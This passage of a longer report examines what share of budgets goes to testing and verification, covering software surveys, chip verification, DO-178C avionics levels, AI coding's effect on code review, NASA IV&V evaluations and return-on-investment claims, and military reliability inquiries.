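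The most widely quoted survey is the World Quality Report, which the consultancy Capgemini, its subsidiary Sogeti and the software company OpenText produce from interviews with senior technology staff. All three sell testing services or tools. Respondents reported that quality assurance and testing took an average of 35 percent of the IT budget in 2015 and 23 percent in 2019. Companies are unlikely to have cut testing by a third in four years. Automation may explain some of the fall, but so could changes in who responded or what they counted as testing.

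Simform, a company that sells software testing, still repeats the 2019 figure without naming the survey, next to an "industry standard" of 15 to 25 percent of project cost. The six chapters on current trends in OpenText's *World Quality Report 2025-26* (2025) cover subjects such as AI, automation and data quality, but none is about budgets.

Testing's share of the IT budget is also a poor guide for a project manager, because that budget covers servers, licenses and the upkeep of old systems as well as new development. If a company spends 40 percent of its IT budget on development, and that includes all of its testing, which is 23 percent of the IT budget, then testing is 57.5 percent of the development budget. The same company could therefore describe testing as 23 percent of its IT budget or as about "half the project."

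Surveys that do ask about development budgets find much lower shares for testing. The trade magazine Housing Technology reports that almost half of organizations commit less than 20 percent of their development budgets to testing. The figure appears to come from a 2023 survey of 109 organizations, commissioned by the testing firm Acutest, which the magazine describes in *Reducing the cost of software quality*. Acutest sells testing, so it has an interest in showing that its customers do too little of it. A sponsor's interest is harder to guess when a survey finds a high share, because a high figure can be used to argue for more spending on tools or to complain about waste.

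At one government agency, ACC, testing's share of cost depended on the size of the change and on whether tests by outside firms were counted. ACC told Computerworld, for its article *Software testing back of queue for govt agencies*, that testing made up about 6 percent of the cost of minor changes to existing systems, and that it would not expect the share to fall below 10 percent for a major project. Including tests by outside firms would raise the average to between 15 and 19 percent.

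### Half of the time in chip design

Chip designers verify a design mostly by simulating it before manufacture, because they can't change the circuits of a finished chip the way a software team can release a corrected version overnight. A logic error may have a workaround in software, but otherwise the company has to correct the design, make new masks (the stencils that print the circuits), and manufacture and test the chip again. Each such round, called a spin, can take months.

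A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic engineers can change after manufacture. Siemens' *Part 5* (2013), from a series of blog posts on its industry survey, notes that many FPGA projects spent less time on verification than projects making fixed chips, and that many had no verification engineers at all. They usually got the design into the lab quickly and looked for faults there. Engineers evidently put off more of the checking when repairs are cheap. But Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, a vendor's summary of the 2024 survey, reports that 87 percent of FPGA projects had let at least one significant bug escape into production.

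These figures come from the Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study. Siemens, which sells verification software, writes the questions and analyzes the answers, and Wilson carries out the survey. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, said in 2013 that he did not ask engineers directly how much of a project's effort went to verification because he expected them to repeat the figure of 70 percent. Almost every article on the subject opened with that figure, he said, but he knew of no credible source for it.

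The study instead asks participants about several related quantities, including the percentage of total project time spent in verification. The average for non-FPGA chips was 49 percent in 2007, 56 percent in both 2010 and 2012, and, according to Siemens, 53 percent in 2018. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), with 320 participants from fixed-chip projects and 284 from FPGA projects, again puts it at roughly half. The trade site SemiWiki, in *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, nonetheless gave a constant share of about 70 percent since 2008, which is the older figure that Foster designed the survey to avoid.

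If verification takes half of a chip project's time, it probably takes much more than half of the labor. In 2022, chip projects had on average about one verification engineer for every design engineer at peak staffing, and the designers themselves spent 49 percent of their time on verification (*Part 8* of Siemens' series on the 2022 study). If verification engineers do only verification, a team of 50 designers and 50 verification engineers puts the equivalent of 74.5 people into verification, about 2.9 times as many as into design. Some processor projects had five verification engineers per designer, which would raise verification's share of the labor to about 92 percent. These calculations treat peak staffing as if it lasted for the whole project, and they leave out everyone who is neither a designer nor a verification engineer.

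In the 2024 survey, verification engineers spent 47 percent of their time debugging. If debugging counts as building, the team's verification share falls from 74.5 to 51 percent. If half of the designers' verification time is also debugging, it falls to 39 percent. Counting debugging entirely as building or entirely as verification is not quite right, because an engineer who traces a failed simulation is still finding out whether the fault lies in the chip or in the test. One engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Debug* said that the answer "depends upon how you define it". In the same article, Foster warned that the survey's figure for verification engineers, then 37 percent, left out the debugging that designers do.

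Verification's share of labor has risen while its share of project time has stayed level, so schedule data alone would miss most of the increase in cost. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of verification engineers per project grew by 6.2 percent a year and the number of designers by 2.7 percent. By 2022, projects had about 2.5 times as many verification engineers and 1.5 times as many designers as in 2007.

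Results got worse despite the extra people. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of fixed-chip projects went into production with the first version they manufactured, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Foster does not think the data identify a cause, though he points to the growing amount of software, security and safety features in each chip. Problems other than verification, such as analog faults, power consumption and manufacturing yield, can also force a project to manufacture another version. The 2026 sample also included unusually many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Even so, the share spent on verification stayed near half while first-time success fell by almost two-thirds, so that share is a poor guide to whether projects check enough.

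The survey's history is less continuous than its charts make it look. Until 2022, participants came from industry lists that included members of Verification Academy, Siemens' own training site, who are likely to take verification more seriously than most. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* describes a switch in 2024 to a commercial sample provider and advises against exact comparisons across that date. It also confirms that the wording of the recurring questions never changed. But the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a sample of 597 people drawn from purchased industry lists, so the company has given two accounts of how it found that year's participants. It did leave its sales team's customer list out of the 2024 sample to limit bias.

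Chip makers have no more reliable numbers. In *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, Ken Albin of Oracle Labs complained that companies chose design tools and methods using cost models based on 40-year-old software data from the days of punch cards.

### Civil avionics and the severity of failure

Aviation regulators require more checking of software whose failure would have worse consequences, but they don't prescribe a percentage of spending. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

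| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, or possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 |
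| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

At level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification, and seven concern writing the requirements, design and code. Independence here means only that someone other than the author does the checking, which is weaker than independence in IV&V.

Moving from level D to level C adds the most objectives. At level D, the developer has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. From level C upward, the developer must also check the detailed design and the code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but one of them is among the most demanding in the standard. The number of objectives that require a second person also rises by twelve.

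That demanding objective concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program may open an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Level C requires tests to run every statement at least once, and a single test that opens the reversers could do that. Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways, which takes a second test in which they stay shut. Level A requires the developer to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes at least four tests:

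1. The lever is pulled and only the left wheels are down, so the reversers open.
2. The lever is not pulled and only the left wheels are down, so they stay shut.
3. The lever is pulled and no wheels are down, so they stay shut.
4. The lever is pulled and only the right wheels are down, so they open.

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of the lever, tests 1 and 3 the effect of the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of the right wheels. In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests at level A but only two at level B. The developer must derive the tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement may be missing or the code may do something nobody asked for.

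There are no good public figures for how much each level adds to the cost. The percentages people cite come mostly from consultants and tool vendors who sell help with certification, and outsiders can't check them because the project accounts are private. Counting objectives doesn't measure cost either, since one objective may take an afternoon and another a year. A developer can still use the levels to decide where to spend, by isolating the few functions that could bring down an aircraft so that the rest of the software qualifies for a lower level. An average share for the whole aircraft would hide the difference in spending between those functions and the rest.

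ISO 26262 sets similar rules for carmakers. Siemens notes that the standard's requirements for redundancy and deliberately injected faults greatly increase the number of cases that chip designers have to verify.

### When writing code becomes cheap

All of these shares date from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. If AI makes the writing cheaper and the checking costs the same, the assurance share rises even though nobody checks anything more carefully. Let s be the original share, and let building now cost a fraction k of what it did. The new share is

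s′ = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With k = 0.5, the ratio of checking to building doubles, so a checking share of 21 percent becomes 35 percent and one of 50 percent becomes 67 percent.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the building is coding. Under Brooks's rule, coding is only a sixth of the schedule. With planning and testing unchanged, halving the coding time would shorten a twelve-month project by one month and raise the testing share from 50 to just under 55 percent.

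When coding gets cheaper, companies will probably build more as well as cut costs. If a project spends $600,000 on coding and $400,000 on checking, and coding then becomes half as expensive, the company can write the same amount of code for $300,000 or twice as much for $600,000.

| | Before | Same code | Twice the code, checked as well as before | Twice the code, original budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
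| Coding | $600,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Checking | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Checking share | 40% | 57% | 57% | 40% |
| Checking per original amount of code | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

In the last column, the company still spends 40 percent of its budget on checking, but it spends half as much checking each piece of code. A company that keeps to a benchmark share while its output grows can end up checking each piece less without anyone deciding to.

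*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a medium-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the main product) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

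Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI was responsible for only part of the rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. By April 2026, developers who submitted code were using an average of $856 a month of the main AI tool, or about $19 for each of 44 pull requests, which is very little compared with an engineer's salary.

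Human checking increased, but by much less than the code did. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total also grew, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, though the number with human comments rose by about two-thirds. Automated AI reviews made up for the shortfall, with the share of pull requests they covered rising from about 19 to 84 percent.

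It is unclear whether quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have caught little that mattered, or the automated reviewers may have done the job well. But some kinds of damage take longer to appear, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

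A less detailed survey had similar results. Tricentis, which sells testing tools, reported that companies are developing software faster with AI and that some release untested code (Digitalisation World, *Navigating AI adoption and software quality in 2026*, 2026). The survey had 2,501 respondents in April 2026 (Graham, *Tricentis 2026 Quality Transformation Report Released*, 2026). They included investors as well as engineers and executives, and not all of them would know what their companies test.

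Checking is also becoming cheaper, which would hold the share down. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8 percent of participants used AI in chip verification beyond trials, mainly to trace faults, generate tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. Only 9.0 percent described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. If AI halved the cost of both building and checking, the share would not change. But an automated review saves money only if it finds roughly the same faults a person would have found. A company that relies on one has to measure how many faults it misses, which adds an assurance cost that its old budget did not include.

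## Comparisons of projects with and without independent checking

Few organizations have tried to compare projects that had independent checking with similar projects that did not. Such comparisons are needed because spending records can't show how a project would have turned out with less checking. Most of them concern independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a body separate from the developers checks their software, and NASA paid for most of them. In one comparison, IV&V was associated with much higher costs and no improvement in the software. In another, the effort needed to remove faults fell by half.

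### Four satellite projects

Page's *Methodology Evaluation* describes a trial by NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, a group that measured how programmers worked. The trial covered four programs for operating satellites from the ground, which Computer Sciences Corporation wrote between 1978 and 1981. All four projects had the usual testing, and the last two also had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. This team checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests, and reported every problem it found but didn't fix any. A typical project of this kind took eight staff-years and produced 57,000 lines of code. The IV&V team averaged 1.1 people, and its work equaled 16 to 18 percent of the development effort.

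The laboratory had a target for each of seven measures. Several of the measures refer to acceptance testing, the last round of tests before a program goes into service.

| Measure | Target | Projects with IV&V |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors | Down 50% | Down 84–90% |
| Complex errors, as a share of design errors | Down 50% | 23% and 26%, up from 18% and 23% |
| Relative cost of fixing an error after acceptance testing began | Down 20–25% | No change |
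| System and acceptance testing, as a share of development cost | Below the earlier projects | 26.6% and 31.1%, slightly below |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | Down 50% | 15.6% and 17.5%, down from 18.2% and 23.0% |
| Errors in operation per thousand lines | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | Above it |
| Developers' effort per thousand lines | At most 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

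The independent verification and validation team clearly helped with requirements, and few requirements problems surfaced unexpectedly late, but the expected savings did not appear. Page had expected the developers to lose about 10 percent of their effort to dealing with the team. Their costs were about 30 percent above average, which he attributed to dealing with the team and to "some other problems".

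Together, the two projects with IV&V cost about 85 percent more than the two without. That figure probably overstates the added cost of IV&V. The developers spent 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, and the IV&V team's work raised the total to about 2.6, roughly 50 percent above the average for such software. The two earlier projects, which had no IV&V, must therefore have been unusually cheap.

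With two projects on each side, one difficult assignment could account for much of the difference. The IV&V team was also not fully independent, since it worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in another part of the company. Page thought inexperience with the method had hurt the trial, and both teams had to compete for time on unreliable computers. He expected IV&V to pay for itself on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, or 5 to 6 for flight software, but he had no results to support those thresholds. The laboratory's paper on the trial, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, likewise concludes that IV&V helped neither the process nor the product in these cases.

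Page's estimates suggest that the method would have been unlikely to pay for itself easily even if it had worked. He assumed that correcting errors during system and acceptance testing took about 15 percent of development cost, and that finding those errors one phase earlier would halve that cost. The saving would be 7.5 percent of development cost, less than half of what the IV&V team cost. Covering the rest would require other savings, such as from fewer failures in operation.

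### Two groups with the same requirements

In the 1990s, researchers at Virginia Tech had two groups design, code and test software from identical requirements, so that differences between assignments could not affect the result. Only one group had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. In each phase, the researchers recorded which faults the groups found and how long it took to remove them. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes the experiment, which NASA's Langley Research Center funded to evaluate an IV&V method that the US Army used.

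*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that the group with independent verification and validation (IV&V) found its errors a full phase earlier than the group without it, and needed half the effort to remove them. The IV&V group also had better documentation, apparently because the IV&V team kept insisting that the developers deal with the problems it reported. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) adds that this group's finished system was substantially more robust in a test of whether it operated correctly. An earlier paper, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), seems to describe the same experiment, so its similar findings are not a replication.

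Each side had only one group, so a single strong programmer could have produced the result. The researchers tested for statistical significance, but recording many faults from two groups gives a precise comparison of those two groups and much weaker evidence of how IV&V would affect others. Arthur, who took part in the experiment, also advocates IV&V, and the subtitle of his paper with Nance calls verification without independence "a recipe for failure".

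Whether halving the removal effort pays for the IV&V team depends on how much a project spends on removing faults. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that IV&V adds 10 to 18 percent to development cost, with larger projects at the lower end. A project would have to be spending 20 to 36 percent of its development budget on removing faults to recover that cost from the halving alone. That is possible on software projects where testing and debugging together take half the budget.

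The two studies differ most in how early faults were found. The Virginia Tech group with IV&V found faults one phase earlier, while the satellite projects found only slightly more of their faults before acceptance testing. If the savings come from early discovery, that would help explain why the satellite projects saved so little.

### Faults in the space shuttle's software

Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, studied the software that updated the space shuttle's flight settings on launch day. They had no second project to compare it with. They counted 695 separate errors in 100 issue reports from the IV&V contractor, Intermetrics, and noted the phase in which the contractor had found each one.

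The contractor had a full set of requirements and design documents to review for five of the software's nine components. Of the 170 errors it found in those five, it found 88 percent before coding began. The other four lacked some or all of the documents, and of the 525 errors the contractor found in them, it found only 25 percent before coding. Neal and colleagues concluded that IV&V is most cost-effective when it begins with the requirements. They also accepted their hypothesis that IV&V had reduced the software's life-cycle cost.

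Their data don't support the second conclusion. They had no figures for the cost of the errors or the IV&V, or for the severity of the errors, and they relied on older studies for the savings from early discovery. They acknowledged these gaps. The count also left out errors that the developers found themselves, so nobody can tell how many of the 695 the developers would have caught anyway. Part of the contrast between the two sets of components was inevitable, because reviewers can't find errors in a design document that doesn't exist. One of the four researchers worked for Intermetrics.

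Zelkowitz and Rus's *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation* examines the shuttle's main flight software, which had undergone IV&V since 1988. By mid-1999 the IV&V contractor had filed about 780 issue reports. About a third concerned documentation, and only about 20 described a problem that could endanger the shuttle or defeat the purpose of a mission. Only one problem in the most dangerous category had flown since IV&V began, and it was in code that was not in use.

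Zelkowitz and Rus report that far fewer defects escaped than in the years before 1988. But NASA did not fly a shuttle without IV&V for comparison, and the developers had their own separate verification teams, so the whole drop can't be attributed to IV&V. The severity ratings are more informative, because they show that fewer than 3 percent of the reports concerned faults that could have caused the loss of a mission. The value of IV&V on this program therefore depended on a small number of findings.

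### How a return on investment is calculated

Most claims that IV&V pays for itself come from a calculation instead of a comparison. An analyst counts the defects that IV&V found early and multiplies them by the extra cost of fixing them later. If n is the number of defects that would otherwise have reached operation, f is the cost of fixing one during testing, m is how many times more a fix costs in operation, and C is the cost of the checking, then

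net gain = n × f × (m − 1) − C.

NASA's *ROI Example* works through an imaginary software release with 100 defects. Each defect costs $1,000 to fix during testing and $10,000 in operation. If the developers test alone, they find 75 defects and the other 25 reach operation, so fixing all 100 costs $325,000. If independent testers catch another 15, only 10 reach operation and the total falls to $190,000. This saves $135,000, or $9,000 for each defect the independent testers catch.

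NASA's example shows a saving from independent testing but doesn't include the cost of that testing, so the return can't be calculated. The table adds two possible testing costs and varies the multiplier.

| A fix in operation costs | Saving on fixes | Net gain if checking costs $50,000 | Net gain if checking costs $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | $15,000 | −$35,000 | −$135,000 |
| 5 times as much | $60,000 | $10,000 | −$90,000 |
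| 10 times as much | $135,000 | $85,000 | −$15,000 |
| 100 times as much | $1,485,000 | $1,435,000 | $1,335,000 |

IV&V looks like an excellent investment at almost any price if the multiplier is 100, but if it is 5 or 10, whether IV&V is worth buying depends on what the testers charge.

The number of defects to credit to IV&V is just as uncertain. Hunt (2012) points out in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* that most such studies assume every defect IV&V finds would otherwise have reached users. If the developers would have caught 10 of the 15 defects in their own later tests, the saving at NASA's multiplier falls to about $45,000.

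Hunt, a consultant, made the same assumption when he worked out how many defects IV&V must prevent to pay for itself. He set the cost of IV&V at 30 percent of development cost and the cost of a defect in service at 100 times the cost of writing a line of code. IV&V then breaks even if, for every thousand lines of code, it removes three defects that would have reached users. He thought delivered software normally had 7 to 10 defects per thousand lines, so IV&V would easily be worth buying. But the satellite programs in Page's study averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 errors per thousand lines in operation. Removing all of them would recover at most a fifth of the cost Hunt assumed for IV&V.

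### The evidence that late fixes cost more

The best-known multipliers for the cost of fixing errors late come from the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose 1981 figures Neal and colleagues quote. Boehm estimated that on a large project, fixing an error costs 5 times as much in preliminary design as it does while writing the requirements, 10 times as much in detailed design, 20 times in coding, 40 times in integration testing and 100 times in operation. Another researcher, Wolverton, gave a similar multiplier of 36 for integration testing, but only 5 for coding, a quarter of Boehm's figure.

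Some summaries of the rule describe costs rising faster than its source does. Neal and colleagues write that the cost may grow "by a factor of four to ten in each subsequent phase". Even fourfold growth at each of five steps would make a fix in operation about 1,000 times as expensive as one in the first phase, which is ten times Boehm's figure. His estimates double or slightly more than double at each step after the first.

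Page's study uses records of the effort programmers spent on actual repairs. An error found after acceptance testing began took 4.4 to 5.9 times as much effort to correct as one found earlier. On the four projects, the effort to correct an error rose by a factor of 7 to 10.5 from coding to operation, a steeper rise than Boehm's fivefold increase over the same interval. The laboratory kept no formal error records before coding, so its data can't be used to confirm the higher multipliers that start from the requirements phase.

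Even good repair records can make early checking look more valuable than it is. Errors that survive several rounds of testing may be the hard ones, which would have taken longer to fix whenever someone found them. Finding them earlier would then save less than the records suggest. Some early repairs are also wasted because the project later drops the feature.

Jones, the software measurement consultant, has another objection, which the tool vendor GrammaTech summarizes on its blog. Running a round of tests costs about the same however many defects it finds, so the cost per defect rises as defects become scarce. Suppose a round costs $10,000 to run and each repair costs $500. Each defect then costs $600 in all if the round finds 100 and $1,500 if it finds 10, although the repairs are no harder. GrammaTech still expects defects to cost much more once a product is in use, because the company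 that delivered it has to service it.

For software like the satellite programs, it is credible that fixing a defect in operation costs 5 to 10 times as much as fixing it during coding. These sources don't contain enough evidence to support multipliers of 100 or more, particularly for every defect. Even those multipliers may be too low for a few faults, because a spacecraft that loses its antenna pointing may be impossible to repair.

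### The 83-to-1 claim

In its 2006 annual report, NASA's IV&V facility claimed a benefit of $1.6 billion for that year, close to a tenth of the agency's budget. It calculated this figure by multiplying the $19 million it had spent on IV&V personnel by a return of 83 to 1.

The facility derived the 83 in three steps:

1. It counted 2,239 severe issues that IV&V had found, meaning ones that had no workaround and would impair a mission objective. They came from the space shuttle, over a period that began no earlier than 1993, and from science missions between 2004 and 2006.
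2. It gave each issue a weight equal to the number of times more a fix would cost in operation than in the phase where IV&V found the issue. The weight for the 794 requirements issues was 200, so they contributed 158,800 of a total of 186,505.
3. It divided 186,505 by 2,239, which gives 83.3.

The result is an average cost multiplier. If the weights are right, fixing these issues in operation would have cost about 83 times as much as fixing them when IV&V found them. But critics point out that a return on investment compares money gained with money spent, and this calculation uses only counts of issues.

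The calculation omits what the developers paid to fix the issues. Multiplying $19 million by 83 gives the right saving only if the fixes cost about as much as the IV&V did, and the calculation includes no evidence that they did. The saving would be about $156 million, or about $8 for each dollar of IV&V, if the fixes had cost $1.9 million, and nearly $16 billion, about as much as NASA's budget, if they had cost $190 million.

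The calculation also assumes that no one else would have found any of the issues before launch. The opposite extreme is to assume that the developers would have found every issue one phase later. A requirements issue would then have cost 5 times as much to fix, rather than 200 times, and the average multiple for all issues would be below 3. The saving would be less than $38 million if the fixes cost $19 million. If they cost $1.9 million, it would be less than $4 million, and IV&V would have cost more than it saved.

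NASA has a better argument than the arithmetic in its report. The count included only severe issues, some of which would have led to the loss of a spacecraft if they hadn't been fixed early. The facility's acting director told SpaceNews that its engineers had caught 248 software flaws in six years that could have ended a mission. If IV&V cost $25 million a year, the total over that period was $150 million. The program would have paid for itself more than three times over if just one of those flaws would have destroyed a $500 million spacecraft and no other check would have caught it. This argument doesn't need a repair multiplier, but it needs evidence of how many of the 248 flaws would have escaped every other check.

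Other estimates are much lower than 83. Hunt quotes a 2008 NASA study that found returns between 1.5 and 12. The study found no common method of calculating returns, and results varied even among case studies that used the same method. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that IV&V starting with the requirements saves 92 to 180 percent of its own cost, which ranges from a net loss of 8 percent of what was spent to a net gain of 80 percent.

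### What NASA spends and which projects it checks

Hunt put the IV&V facility's annual budget at $25 million to $30 million in 2012. NASA can't afford to give IV&V to every project, so it sets priorities by how much a failure would cost. NASA's *SWE-141*, the rule that governs selection, requires IV&V for:

- human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and those that carry significant radioactive material;
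- projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones of high priority, if NASA has put their payload in one of its two least risk-tolerant classes;
- any other project that the head of the responsible directorate selects.

Within each project, the IV&V team assesses the risks and concentrates on the software whose failure would do the most damage. If NASA's central IV&V budget can't cover a project that meets the criteria, the project has to pay for the work itself or get a waiver.

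NASA's Inspector General found in *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* that the money for IV&V regularly ran out. In fiscal 2014 the agency selected 17 projects for IV&V but could fund only 13. The four left out were a communications satellite and three Earth-observing missions, which measured soil moisture, ice and gravity. These projects had to accept the risk or reduce it another way.

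NASA was spending part of the budget on a building. In 1992 it had given West Virginia University's research corporation $10 million to build the IV&V facility. The corporation was to own the building and pay for its upkeep, but NASA kept paying, at a cost of more than $82 million over 20 years. In 2010 NASA also spent $993,000 on a new roof, although it didn't own the building. The Inspector General estimated that cheaper premises could save up to $9.7 million between fiscal 2015 and 2018, or about $2.4 million a year. If the 2012 budget still applied in 2014, the 13 funded projects received an average of about $2 million each, so the annual saving might have paid for one more project.

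### What the last part of the checking buys

These studies compare projects with and without independent verification and validation (IV&V). Developers in both groups also did their own testing, so the studies estimate what IV&V adds to that testing. IV&V often cost around 15 percent as much as development. None of the studies varied the amount spent on it, so they don't show whether spending 5 percent would have found most of the same faults or whether 25 percent would have found many more.

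Suppose that in NASA's imaginary release, the first $50,000 of independent testing catches 10 of the 15 extra defects and a second $50,000 catches the other five. The first $50,000 saves $90,000, but the second saves only $45,000, which is less than it costs. The project would therefore do better to stop halfway, even though the full $100,000 of testing saves $135,000.

Radatz's estimates suggest that the timing of IV&V can matter as much as the amount spent on it. IV&V recovers 92 to 180 percent of its cost when it begins with the requirements, but only 20 to 28 percent when it begins at the coding phase. Adding checkers late, after a project has run into trouble, therefore saves the least.

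Silva and Lopes's *Independent Test Verification* gives a cost per finding, which the other studies lack. Their company reviewed the tests of 11 aerospace systems that experienced developers had already tested. In about 2,300 hours, its engineers raised 535 issues and classed 117 of them as major. That is about 20 hours for each major issue, or $2,000 if an hour costs $100. At that price, the review is worth buying if a major issue would cause more than $2,000 of damage on average. However, the company rated its own findings, and an issue could count as "major" just because important information was missing. The average also includes issues that were easy to find, so the last few probably took much longer than 20 hours each.

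NASA has had chances to measure the value of additional independent checking. In 1992 the shuttle program cut the number of flight software functions that received independent verification and validation (IV&V) from 15 to six. Faults found later in the other nine would indicate the value of the wider coverage. NASA could also compare the 13 missions that had IV&V funding in 2014 with the four that didn't, but the comparison would be misleading if it funded its riskiest projects first.

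The two studies with a comparison group cover six development efforts. The satellite programs are from around 1980 and the Virginia Tech experiment is from the 1990s. People wrote all the code then, and programmers in the NASA trial had to book time on a shared mainframe. The results are too few and too old to estimate a rate of return for a modern budget.

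## Inquiries into failures where testing was cut or missed

An inquiry into a failure can often identify the test that would have caught the fault and explain why nobody ran it. Such cases are easy to misread without a count that includes successes. Between 1984 and 2006, 136 US military systems went through operational testing, and evaluators judged 36 unsuitable. Suitability covers safety, reliability, ease of maintenance, availability and the ability to work with other systems, so a weapon that hits its targets can still be unsuitable because it keeps breaking down.

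### Three unreliable aircraft

In October 2006 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) asked IDA how much an "unsuitable" verdict costs, and how much of that cost a program can avoid by acting during development. *Cost of Unsuitability* (Lo, Balaban and colleagues, 2008) answered for three aircraft and considered only unsuitability due to poor reliability. It defined the cost of unsuitability as the extra lifetime spending on mechanics, repairs and spare parts for an unreliable aircraft, compared with one that just met its reliability requirement.

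Aircraft usually become more reliable as crews gain experience, so crediting the whole improvement to repairs would exaggerate what the repairs achieved. The researchers therefore projected each aircraft's reliability to maturity, when this learning is assumed to stop:

reliability at maturity = reliability now × (flight hours at maturity / flight hours now)^β

In its operational test, the F-22 averaged 0.5 hours between unscheduled repairs, after the fleet had flown 7,870 hours. With a learning rate (β) of 0.14, taken from the F-15 and F-16, the projected average at 100,000 fleet hours was 0.71 hours. After three years and about $295 million of repairs, the aircraft averaged 0.69 hours, which raised the projection to 0.79. Measured reliability had risen by 38 percent, but only the 11 percent rise in the projection was credited to the repairs.

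| | F-22 fighter | MV-22 tiltrotor | C-17 transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the program invested in reliability | After the unsuitable verdict | After the unsuitable verdict | During development |
| Hours between failures or repairs, projected before the investment | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Hours required | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Hours projected after the investment | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| Lifetime cost of the original shortfall | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
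| Savings per dollar invested | $2.80 | $5.70 | $18.30 |
| The same, per million flight hours | $2.30 | $2.00 | $3.50 |

The billion-dollar costs depend heavily on how ambitious the requirement was. No earlier fighter had done better than 0.62 hours. The F-22 was on course to beat that record, yet the cost of missing its requirement was still put at $6.7 billion. The MV-22's requirement was lowered to 0.9 hours in 2001. On Lo and colleagues' fitted cost curve, missing that lower target would cost 11.3 × ln(0.9/0.82), or about $1.1 billion.

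The returns don't have this problem, because they compare each aircraft before and after the investment. They favor acting early, though the $18.30 overstates the advantage because the C-17 fleet was expected to fly more than four times as many hours as the F-22 fleet. The C-17's spending is also the least certain of the three, because nobody recorded it separately and the researchers had to infer it from contract overruns. The contractor told them that most of the 1991 overrun was overhead, so they assumed that 30 percent of the overrun had gone to reliability. If the whole overrun had, the adjusted return would drop from $3.50 to about $2.50, little better than the F-22's. The researchers called their results suggestive because they had studied only three aircraft.

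None of these figures is a return on testing, because the money paid for redesigning parts and refitting aircraft, which counts as building. Tests had already exposed the poor reliability, so more testing would only have confirmed what the Pentagon knew. After the two aircraft were judged unsuitable, the F-22 still went into full production, while the MV-22 stayed in low-rate production as engineers worked on it.

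Later results were no better. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) reported that only about 75 percent of systems had been found suitable over 25 years. Evaluators found four of eight programs unsuitable in 2007 and two of six in 2008. A Defense Science Board task force blamed the high failure rate on programs largely abandoning reliability growth, the practice of testing a design, fixing what breaks and testing again, over the previous 15 years. It wanted programs to resume the practice, which would require money to pay for fixes as well as tests.

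### Why six weapon programs tested less

GAO (1979) reviewed six programs that were still in development, with an estimated $12 billion in development and procurement costs. In five of them, the military had reduced or skipped tests meant to settle technical doubts that could affect success in battle, without any clear assessment of the risk. The sixth, the MK-12A reentry vehicle, which carries a nuclear warhead back through the atmosphere, had been approved for production before its flight tests began.

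GAO's figures for the missile programs show how much testing was cut. If all n missiles tested work, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The last two columns apply this formula to GAO's figures.

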